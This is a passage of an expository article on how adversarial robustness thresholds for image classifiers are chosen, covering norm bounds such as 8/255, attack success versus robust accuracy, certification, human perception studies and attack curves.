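# Setting Adversarial Robustness Thresholds: Perturbation Size, Attack Success and Human Perception

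## Perturbation size, attack success and the usual limits

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of it concerns alterations small enough that the picture looks much the same. An adversarial robustness threshold states how large an alteration a model must withstand. Setting one requires a way to measure alterations and a way to count failures, and both are fairly settled. It is harder to find a reason for choosing one size over another. Researchers have mostly inherited the limits in common use, and the arguments for those limits are weaker than their widespread use suggests.

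### Measuring one change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the field its best-known illustration. They started from a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern to it. To a person the result is still a photograph of a panda, but GoogLeNet's answer changed to "gibbon". They computed the pattern with what they called the fast gradient sign method:

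η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. The method uses only that direction and moves every value by the same amount, ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007. After GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, this corresponds to one step in an 8-bit image, where colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

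The difference between the original and the manipulated version is the perturbation. A norm is a rule for reducing it to one number, and four such rules are in use. Suppose a grey image has just four pixels, with values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146, 200 and 50. The perturbation is (3, −4, 0, 0), and its size depends on the rule:

| Norm | Rule | Size of (3, −4, 0, 0) |
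|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values that changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 |

Had the attacker moved all four pixels by 4, the L-infinity size would still be 4, but the L0, L1 and L2 sizes would rise to 4, 16 and 8. So a limit in one norm does not translate into a limit in another without further assumptions about the image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that a model can resist dense perturbations spread over the whole input, which L2 and L-infinity capture, yet be much weaker against sparse ones, which L0 and L1 capture. Units are a lesser problem, but they can also cause confusion. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, so a limit of "8" in one paper can be the same as "8/255"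 (about 0.031) in another.

Epsilon, or the norm bound, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 permits any change to the image that moves no colour value by more than 8 grey levels. The bound is part of a threat model, a statement of what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also consider the attacker's goal, since forcing one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) is a different task from forcing any wrong label.

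The rest of the threat model, such as the attacker's access to the classifier, can matter as much as epsilon. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an L-infinity epsilon of 16 grey levels. When they fed the manipulated files straight into the classifier, their strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 1.0%. When they printed the same images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs, accuracy was 60.0%, against 71.1% for photographs of unaltered prints. They ran each comparison on only about a hundred images, but the difference is far too large for the small sample to explain.

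### Counting failures, and the bounds on either side

Two percentages describe how an attack went, and it is easy to read one as the other. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors at a given epsilon. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines it this way, dividing by the number of inputs that the classifier got right to begin with. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The two are connected:

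robust accuracy = accuracy on unaltered inputs × (1 − attack success rate)

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under what they describe as their hardest attack. The attack success rate, measured on the images the classifier first got right, was therefore 1 − 45.8/87.3, or about 47.5%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives 54.2%, which is too high because it includes images the classifier got wrong without any attack.

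Neither percentage means much without the epsilon used to measure it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attack with no bound on its size should always succeed. Its success rate is therefore uninformative, and evaluations should report the size of the change it needed instead. When the size is bounded, the success rate depends heavily on the bound, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack may do well at one value of epsilon and poorly at others.

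Robust accuracy depends on a more basic quantity, the minimal adversarial distance d*(x), which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer on an input x. For inputs that the model already gets wrong, d*(x) is zero. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of test inputs with d*(x) > ε, and plotting that share against ε gives what Scionis and colleagues call the robustness–perturbation curve. Nobody can compute d*(x) exactly for a network of realistic size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy within a norm bound is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice the known exact methods become far too slow as networks grow.

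Successful attacks give upper bounds on the minimal adversarial distance, and certificates give lower bounds. Suppose an attack finds a manipulated image at distance 3 that the model misclassifies. The minimal adversarial distance is then at most 3, and it may be smaller because the attack may have missed a closer image. A failed attack gives no bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, changes the model's answer on a given input. If the certified radius is 1 in this example, the minimal adversarial distance is between 1 and 3.

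The same ordering holds over a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least epsilon. True robust accuracy is never lower than certified accuracy and never higher than the accuracy under any particular attack. Accuracy under a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on manipulated images made with a single gradient step. At a bound of 16 grey levels, the classifier kept 73.9% accuracy against the same single-step attack but only 1.5% against a version that takes many small steps.

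Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also be very close. RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. Its designers trained it for verification, which reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues observe that for networks not trained for certification, certified figures are often far below the true robust accuracy.

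### Model failure, noticing and recognition

All of these quantities concern the model. A person looking at the image has two thresholds of their own, and the literature on limits has tended to conflate them with each other and with the point at which the model fails.

The noticing threshold is the perturbation size at which people detect, at a stated rate, that an input has changed. In psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, the corresponding measure is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change an observer detects at a fixed rate, conventionally half the time. It is a statistical quantity because the same observer will spot a change on one trial and miss it on the next, so experimenters need many trials to estimate it. Anyone who uses a different rate, such as 75%, has to state it. The result also varies with the situation and the observer's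 motivation. For many senses, the just-noticeable difference is roughly a constant proportion of the starting level (Weber's law), so a fixed step is easier to detect on a faint stimulus than on a strong one. An L-infinity bound allows the same step for every pixel value, though the way image formats space their grey levels partly offsets this difference in visibility.

The recognition threshold is the perturbation size at which people stop giving the input its original label at a stated rate. It can be much higher than the size at which a classifier begins to fail. In their physical-world study, Kurakin and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on 50,000 ImageNet images with bounds from 2 to 128 grey levels. The classifier's accuracy had already fallen by half at 2. They judged that changes up to 16 looked like a little noise, if viewers noticed them at all. For that model and attack,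 the classifier therefore began to fail at or below 2 grey levels, far below the size at which people stopped recognising the images. Accuracy stayed roughly flat until 32 and then fell towards zero at 128. This later drop is a poor measure of vulnerability, because by 128 the method was destroying the picture and people could no longer recognise it either.

The human threshold used to set the limit should depend on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues separate indistinguishable perturbations, which a person cannot detect even beside the original, from content-preserving ones, which can be obvious as long as the content survives. As an example of a content-preserving attack, they describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automated copyright filter. Viewers cooperate with the pirate and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so a filter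 that withstands only invisible changes offers little protection. An attacker who must avoid making a human bystander suspicious has less freedom, although the bystander rarely has the original for comparison.

The recognition threshold also limits how large epsilon can sensibly be. Most definitions of robustness assume that every perturbation within the bound leaves the correct label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies what happens when this assumption fails. If the bound allows changes that turn one digit into another, the model should change its answer when that happens, and a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. A benchmark that still compares answers with the original label will count that mistake as robustness.

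### Where the customary limits came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought adversarial examples in neural networks to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They set no limit on perturbation size. They searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would produce a wrong label, using an approximation because they could not compute the exact minimum, and reported the average size of the perturbations they found. They described the changes as imperceptible, but based this on their own inspection of the images.

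Goodfellow and colleagues instead set a limit on perturbation size, which they justified by the precision of cameras and file formats. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond differently to two inputs if every element of their difference is smaller than that precision. This also explains their choice of the L-infinity norm, which limits the size of every element. The argument is clear, but it only justifies perturbations of up to about one grey level, the perturbation size in their panda example.

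Their other experiments used much larger perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. They gave a different reason for this in a footnote, arguing that each MNIST pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with perturbations that span a range of 0.5, and that "human observers can read such images without difficulty." This claim about recognition is plausible, but they reported no experiment with readers. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 on rescaled images and gave no reason.

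In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues stated their bounds in grey levels, tried values up to 128 and then used 16 or less in all further experiments. They chose this range partly on the impression, already mentioned, that such changes look like small noise if a viewer perceives them at all, and partly because attacks within it already produced plenty of errors. They ran no perception test, and the second reason is unrelated to human perception. Their paper on large-scale training reports that the fast gradient sign method gave error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for perturbations of 2 to 32 grey levels. In training, they drew epsilon at random between 0 and 16, because networks trained at one fixed value became robust only to that value. They tabulated results for a doubling series of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

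The values that stuck are those of Mądry and colleagues. Their paper recast robust training as a problem with two nested parts, in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation from an allowed set S and the trainer picks parameters θ that make the resulting loss L as small as possible on average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Measured robustness depends on S, the set of allowed perturbations, which Mądry and colleagues wrote that they chose to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They used the L-infinity ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied, and called for more comprehensive notions of similarity in future work. They set epsilon to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 (8/255) on CIFAR-10, without giving a reason for either number or testing either on human observers.

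One can reconstruct some constraints on the MNIST value of 0.3. The same paper notes that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey and so defeat any classifier, which sets a hard upper limit of 0.5. Read literally, though, the 2014 ink argument covers a range of only 0.5, while a bound of 0.3 in either direction spans 0.6. A few months later, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) described attempts to retrain the MNIST network at bounds from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training did not succeed above 0.3, which the paper attributed to distortion being "clearly perceptible" at such sizes. This explanation seems to confuse whether the distortion is noticeable with whether the digit is still recognisable. A change of 0.3, about 76 grey levels, is also visible, and visible noise does not by itself make a digit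 unlearnable.

No comparable reconstruction is available of how 8/255 was chosen for CIFAR-10. It probably became standard because researchers wanted to compare results. Croce and colleagues report that it became common practice to test new attacks on the models released by Mądry's group and one other group, and results at a different epsilon would not have been directly comparable. When Croce and colleagues built their benchmark in 2020, they set the L-infinity bound at 8/255 and the L2 bound at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the L-infinity bound at 4/255 for ImageNet. They say they rely on thresholds from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every input within the bound.

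That reason differs from the earlier ones. Szegedy and colleagues had written of imperceptible changes and Mądry and colleagues of perceptual similarity, but by 2020 the criterion was an unchanged label, which concerns recognition. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field's security research, had already said that epsilon is chosen to keep the class the same, and that the whole set-up is a "toy game" for basic research and should not be primarily about human perception. The value of 8 stayed the same while its justification changed. It may well meet the newer criterion on most CIFAR-10 images, but none of these papers checked, and finding out what people see at 8/255 requires experiments with observers. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues called the single benchmark value arbitrary.

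Robust accuracy at that value has still improved considerably. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% under attack. The best robust accuracy is now 73.71%, from a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%, so the attack success rate is about 21%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which drew on the leaderboard in July 2026, counted 98 robust models at this setting and gave their publication dates as 2018 to 2024, so the record appears to have stood for about two years.

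The record network's score remains an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. This happened to the entry just below it, MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the record network. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every entry, and would have ranked first. An attack adapted to the filtering step lowered its score to 73.10%.

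## Why one norm bound does not carry over between inputs and tasks

A customary limit, such as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, means something different when applied to another classifier. The change per pixel that an L2 bound allows depends on the number of pixels, and two perturbations of equal size in every norm can look quite different to a person.

### The number of values in the input

L1, L2 and L-infinity belong to one family, the Lp norms. For a perturbation δ with d values and any p of at least 1,

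‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount ε, the L-infinity size is ε whatever the size of the image, but the L2 size is ε√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A full change of 8/255 therefore has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 limit of 0.5. In the other direction, a guarantee of 0.5 in L2 covers all L-infinity perturbations only up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. Larger images widen the gap:

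| Input | Values (d) | L2 size of a full 8/255 change | L-infinity size covered by an L2 guarantee of 0.5 | Covered by an L2 guarantee of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 | 9.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 | 4.6/255 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 | 0.66/255 |
| Photograph, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 16.2 | 0.25/255 | 0.49/255 |

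ImageNet classifiers commonly take 224 × 224 inputs. Changing every value in an input of this size by one grey level, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, gives an L2 size of 1.52. This change is much like the one in the panda example, and it falls outside an L2 guarantee of 1.0.

Some of this is an effect of resolution. Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image and its perturbation to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block. The picture and the L-infinity size stay the same, but each change now occurs 49 times, so the L2 size is seven times larger. An L2 bound of 0.5 on the small image therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the large one, and keeping it at 0.5 makes the robustness requirement seven times weaker.

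Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how people interpret certificates, give the general conversion rule as a theorem. Suppose the certified radius on some input is rₚ in the Lp norm. Measured in another norm, Lq, the certificate covers perturbations up to

r_q = min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · rₚ

and above that size some perturbations fall outside the certified region. Their short proof finds where the two regions touch. Two inequalities give the same result.

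The first case is q < p. If δ is scaled so that its Lq size is 1, no |δᵢ| can exceed 1, so |δᵢ|^p ≤ |δᵢ|^q for every i, and the Lp size is also at most 1. Therefore ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ‖δ‖_q for every δ, and the guarantee carries over at the same radius. It cannot carry over at a larger radius, because a change to a single value has the same size in both norms. The factor d^(1/q − 1/p) is at least 1 in this case, so the minimum in the formula is 1.

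When q > p, (Σ|δᵢ|^p / d)^(1/p) is at most (Σ|δᵢ|^q / d)^(1/q) by the power-mean inequality. Rearranging gives ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q, so any perturbation with Lq size up to d^(1/q − 1/p) · rₚ stays within the certified region. The two sides are equal when all d values change by the same amount, so again no larger radius works.

With p = 2 and q = ∞, the factor is 1/√d, as in the table. With the norms swapped, the factor is 1, so an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers L2 perturbations only up to 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker with a larger L2 allowance could change a single value by more than 8/255. Converting an L2 guarantee of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 to L-infinity and back reduces it to 0.009. The model may well resist perturbations outside the converted region, but the certificate does not cover them, and an attacker can use whichever norm the defender did not certify.

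Enlarging the L2 ball until it contains every L-infinity perturbation of interest does not help either, because the ball then contains many other perturbations too. On CIFAR-10 the required radius of 1.74 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white (√3 is 1.73). At 224 × 224 the required radius of 12.2 is enough to turn a block of 7 × 7 pixels from black to white. The problem is worse on MNIST, where the customary L-infinity bound of 0.3 corresponds to an L2 radius of 8.4. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2, so an L2 ball of radius 8.4 around the 7 would contain the 9. The same two digits are 0.996 apart in L-infinity. For this reason the presentation favors L-infinity where the label is supposed to stay fixed, though it adds that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

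### Equal size, different appearance

Dividing the L2 size by √d removes the effect of dimension and gives the root-mean-square change per value. Engineers have long used its square, the mean squared error (MSE), to grade compressed and transmitted images. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, argue that it predicts human judgements of image quality badly. They altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways, each with an MSE between 306 and 313, a root-mean-square change of about 17.5 grey levels. The photograph still looks good after a contrast stretch or a uniform change in brightness, but noise, blur and heavy JPEG compression obviously damage it.

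They trace the failure to assumptions that the MSE shares with every Lp norm. These measures do not depend on the order of the pixels, the sign of each error or any relation between the errors and the underlying image, and all pixels count equally. To show why the signs matter, they added 20 grey levels to every pixel of an image, then made a second version in which the sign of the 20 was random at each pixel. Every Lp norm gives these two perturbations the same size, but the uniform change only brightens the picture, while the random one covers it in grain.

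Wang and Bovik's example of unequal pixels is the most relevant to choosing an epsilon. Noise of uniform strength looked severe on the face and other smooth areas but was practically invisible over patterns and textures. A bound strict enough for a clear sky is therefore needlessly strict for foliage, even within one photograph. Wang and Bovik present their examples as demonstrations and do not report how many observers viewed them, but the differences are large enough for readers to see.

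Small shifts produce the opposite mismatch. When Wang and Bovik moved the Einstein photograph slightly to the left or right, the MSE rose to 873 and 871, nearly three times that of the noisy version, but the loss of visible quality was negligible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that images change abruptly at the edges of objects, so a one-pixel shift puts light values where dark ones were and produces a huge L2 distance.

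In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested whether people notice small image shifts. They cropped patches of 256 × 256 pixels from 50 photographs, moved the cropping window by 0 to 9 pixels, and showed each pair side by side to 30 people, who judged whether the two patches were the same. The participants answered "same" for 93.3% of the identical pairs, 80.7% of those shifted by one pixel, 56.0% at two pixels and 34.7% at three. They knew the patches might be shifted, which probably made them more sensitive than a casual viewer. Classifiers can be less tolerant of shifts than people. Ghildyal and Liu cite an earlier finding that a one-pixel translation changed a network's top answer on 30% of 1,000 images.

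*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had rotated or shifted slightly until a classifier failed. The L2 distances from the originals were at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distances at least 0.87, both roughly thirty times the benchmark limits.

### Testing the norm ball on people

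Shifted images show that a small norm is not necessary for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues also asked whether it is sufficient. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that it is, pointing out that an attacker can change an image's content a good deal with a small-norm perturbation, for instance by erasing a few important edges.

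The researchers recruited 399 people online and asked each to sort 25 small images into ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial examples that fooled a robustly trained classifier but were supposed to look like the originals. A third group saw images at a similar or equal distance from the originals, designed to mislead people as well. For MNIST, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, an attack algorithm kept the norm at its limit while pushing each image towards either high or low structural similarity, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

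| Perturbation size | Dataset | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct, made to look similar | Correct, made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, on average 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In a study by Sharif and colleagues, people could label 79% of one set of images and 36% of the other at the same L-infinity limit, so the norm does not determine whether people recognise the content. The study is weaker evidence against the limits now in use, because it tested much larger perturbations. Its L2 size of 6 is twelve times the benchmark value of 0.5, and its L-infinity size of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, compared with the customary 8. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold might be sufficient.

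They also measured recognition, and people generally notice a change well before they mislabel an image. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, measured when people notice a change, using a design that needs no epsilon. They treated each kind of perturbation as a direction away from the original image and let people move along it until they saw a difference. If a norm described perception correctly, people would stop at the same distance under that norm in every direction.

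The experiment used three 299 × 299 pixel photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and ten perturbation directions for each. Eight directions changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts. The set ranged from one red value to all 268,203 values, and its shape was a central box, scattered dots or the area around the animal's eyes. The other two came from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), a related method that takes many steps. Participants pressed arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the perturbation and submitted the image when it became just noticeably different. Of the 68 people recruited, 42 passed all four attention checks.

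For each norm, Sen and colleagues divided the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest. A norm that matched human perception perfectly would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was about 14 for L-infinity on all three photographs, 11 to 18 for the less common L3, 90 to 143 for L2, and more than 46,000 for L1. Several alternatives to pixel norms, including structural similarity, did worse than L2.

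The L1 and L2 ratios mostly repeat the point about dimension. On the macaw, the largest L2 distance was 4,402, reached when every value had moved by about 8.5 grey levels. The ratio of 95.7 puts the smallest at about 46, which fits a change to one red value. About half of the responses for single-value changes were "gave up", and this calculation excludes them, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Comparing two perturbations that both cover the whole macaw is more informative. People noticed the PGD noise at an L2 distance of 1,049, an average of 2 grey levels, but needed 8.5 when the change moved every value smoothly towards mid-grey.

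*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, shows that choosing another value of p would not solve the problem. On the cat photograph, two of the perturbation directions each changed 288 red values by the same amount a, so both perturbations have size a · 288^(1/p). Any Lp norm therefore predicts the same noticing threshold for both. The median threshold was 62 grey levels when the 288 values were scattered at random and 37 when they lay around the eyes, where people tend to look.

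The common L-infinity bound of 8 grey levels allowed some changes that people noticed and excluded some that they did not. When noise was added to the panda image along the fast gradient sign direction, people noticed it at 4 grey levels, so a human inspector would probably catch an attacker who used the full 8. In the middle of the cat photograph, people did not notice a change to a box of 8 × 12 pixels until it reached 35 grey levels, but the Inception V3 classifier switched its answer to "lynx" from 20 onwards. A defender who tests only up to 8 would miss every attack between 20 and 35. Lowering the bound to 3 would exclude the visible noise on the panda but would not help with the cat, while raising it to 34 would cover the unnoticed changes to the cat but still allow visible noise on the panda.

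Three photographs are a small sample. Participants could also return to the original whenever they liked, which an inspector usually cannot do, so their thresholds are probably low. The procedure is less likely to explain the large differences between directions, since it was the same for all of them. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those did so because earlier papers had.

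### Tables with unlike features

The values in an image at least share a unit. A loan application may contain an age in years, an income in dollars, a count of missed payments and a type of employment, and an L2 norm over these adds squared years to squared dollars. Suppose an applicant overstates her age by 3 years or her income by $500. The false income is the larger perturbation if income is recorded in dollars (500 against 3), but the smaller one if it is recorded in thousands of dollars (0.5 against 3).

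The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 15 years for age, $40,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, an L-infinity epsilon of 0.1 allows changes of 1.5 years, $4,000 and a tenth of a missed payment. Missed payments are whole numbers, so the smallest possible change to that feature is outside the bound. An epsilon of 1 allows that change, but it also allows age to change by 15 years and income by $40,000. For employment type, the size of a switch between categories depends on how the analyst coded them. Choosing the scales therefore sets a separate bound for every feature, even though epsilon is a single number.

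The scales also depend on the data. Cullen and colleagues note that a certified radius of 2 means little by itself, since all the other samples might lie within 2 of the certified one, or none might. For tabular data, a bound cannot be justified even loosely by what the eye would miss, because a clerk can read every digit of a false income. Whether the clerk objects depends on whether the figure is plausible and whether there is a payslip to compare it with. A defensible limit would have to start from which entries an applicant can falsify and by how much.

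### What remains of the case for norm bounds

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm bounds while granting that a norm ball cannot represent every harmless change. Several of its arguments do not depend on the norm matching human perception, so the human experiments do not refute them. Whether these arguments can justify a particular epsilon is a separate question.

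One argument for norm balls is that a proof needs an exact description of the permitted perturbations, and nobody can write one down for semantic similarity in general. If a second neural network judged similarity instead, an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, making the certificate unsound. This is a good reason to prove robustness within norm balls, but it does not favor any particular radius. It also does not restrict proofs to pixel norms, because shifts and rotations can be described exactly too. Mangal and colleagues cite work that bounds the parameters of a rotation rather than the pixel differences it causes.

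They also cite that work to support the claim that robustness in Lp norms is the "bedrock" for other kinds. This seems right for methods, since the same techniques apply when the bounded quantity is an angle or a displacement. It is less certain that robustness itself carries over. Mangal and colleagues point to findings that better Lp robustness can improve robustness to other changes, but *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations. Both can be true, since a model can become more robust to a change and still be vulnerable to it. A model that scores well at 8/255 therefore still needs to be tested directly on shifts.

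Mangal and colleagues also list benefits unrelated to attacks, such as better transfer to new tasks and more interpretable predictions. These are reasons to train with norm-bounded perturbations, but the epsilon that helps most in training may not be the one a deployed model should have to withstand.

Their strongest argument treats the norm bound as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A model that fails inside a very small ball fails on changes too small to excuse the error, even if other harmless changes lie outside the ball. This argument depends on the usual assumption that every image in the ball keeps its true label. Mangal and colleagues build this assumption into their formal guarantee for certified accuracy, and also require that inputs from different classes lie at least 2ε apart. Measuring distances between the images in a dataset can test only the separation.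 The hand-edited digits that misled Sharif and colleagues' participants were in no dataset, and they show how the true label can change within the ball even when a dataset passes the separation test.

The argument therefore holds at small radii and weakens as epsilon grows. Mangal and colleagues track progress in certification at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. On CIFAR-10 this permits a change of 36 grey levels to one value, or about 0.65 of a grey level to every value, and it seems unlikely that either would lead anyone to relabel a picture. This radius is easy to defend as a minimum, but it is low. The slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that Sharif and colleagues measured are more than a hundred times that distance from the originals.

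## Measuring attack success as the perturbation grows

A bound small enough to defend easily, such as 36/255 in L2, may be much smaller than the changes an attacker would use. Testers can postpone choosing a bound by measuring how often attacks succeed at every perturbation size, or epsilon. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of epsilon. An attack curve plots the attack success rate against epsilon. If the accuracy on unaltered inputs is also known, this curve can be converted into the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

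### Building an attack curve

The tester draws a random sample of labelled inputs and sets aside those the model gets wrong without any attack, leaving M inputs. On each of these, the tester runs several attacks that search for the smallest change, in a chosen norm, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The tester keeps the smallest change that any of them finds. If d(x) is its size, then

attack success rate at ε = (number of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) / M

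The attacks have to suit the norm and the model. Some try to find the smallest change that causes a wrong answer for each input, and these results can be used to plot the curve. Others, including PGD in its usual form, look for any change within a fixed bound that causes a wrong answer. They show only whether the attack succeeded on each input at that bound, so the tester has to repeat them at many bounds.

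Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs correctly and a tester runs two attacks on each. The invented figures below are L-infinity perturbation sizes in grey levels.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 12 | none |
| Attack B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 14 | none | 20 |
| Smallest found | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 20 |

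Each image raises the curve by 10 percentage points at its own smallest distance:

```
100% |                                                           #
 90% |                                   #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 80% |                          #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 70% |                    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 60% |                 #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
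 50% |              #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 40% |           #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 30% |        #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 20% |        #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 10% |     #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
     +------------------------------------------------------------
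        1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
                        epsilon (grey levels)
```

The curve reaches 50% at 5 grey levels, while the conventional median is 5.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth distances. The 10% point, the smallest epsilon at which a tenth of the images fail, is 2. At an epsilon of 8, attack A succeeds on five images and attack B on six. Together they succeed on seven of the ten images, so the success rate is 70%.

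Ten images are far too few to pin that rate down. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion p measured on n cases, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 10 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. The same rate on 1,000 images would give 67% to 73%. The 10% point is even less certain because it depends on a single image. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 40%. These intervals account for luck in which images the tester drew, but not for weak attacks, which always push the measured success rate below the true one.

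### Distance compared with accuracy at one bound

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared the two kinds of measurement on two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture. One had ordinary training, and the other was also trained on images with random noise and other random alterations. Their main attack moved in steps of 0.0003, less than a tenth of a grey level, and stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. They then ran a different attack on the same image and kept the smaller of the two distances.

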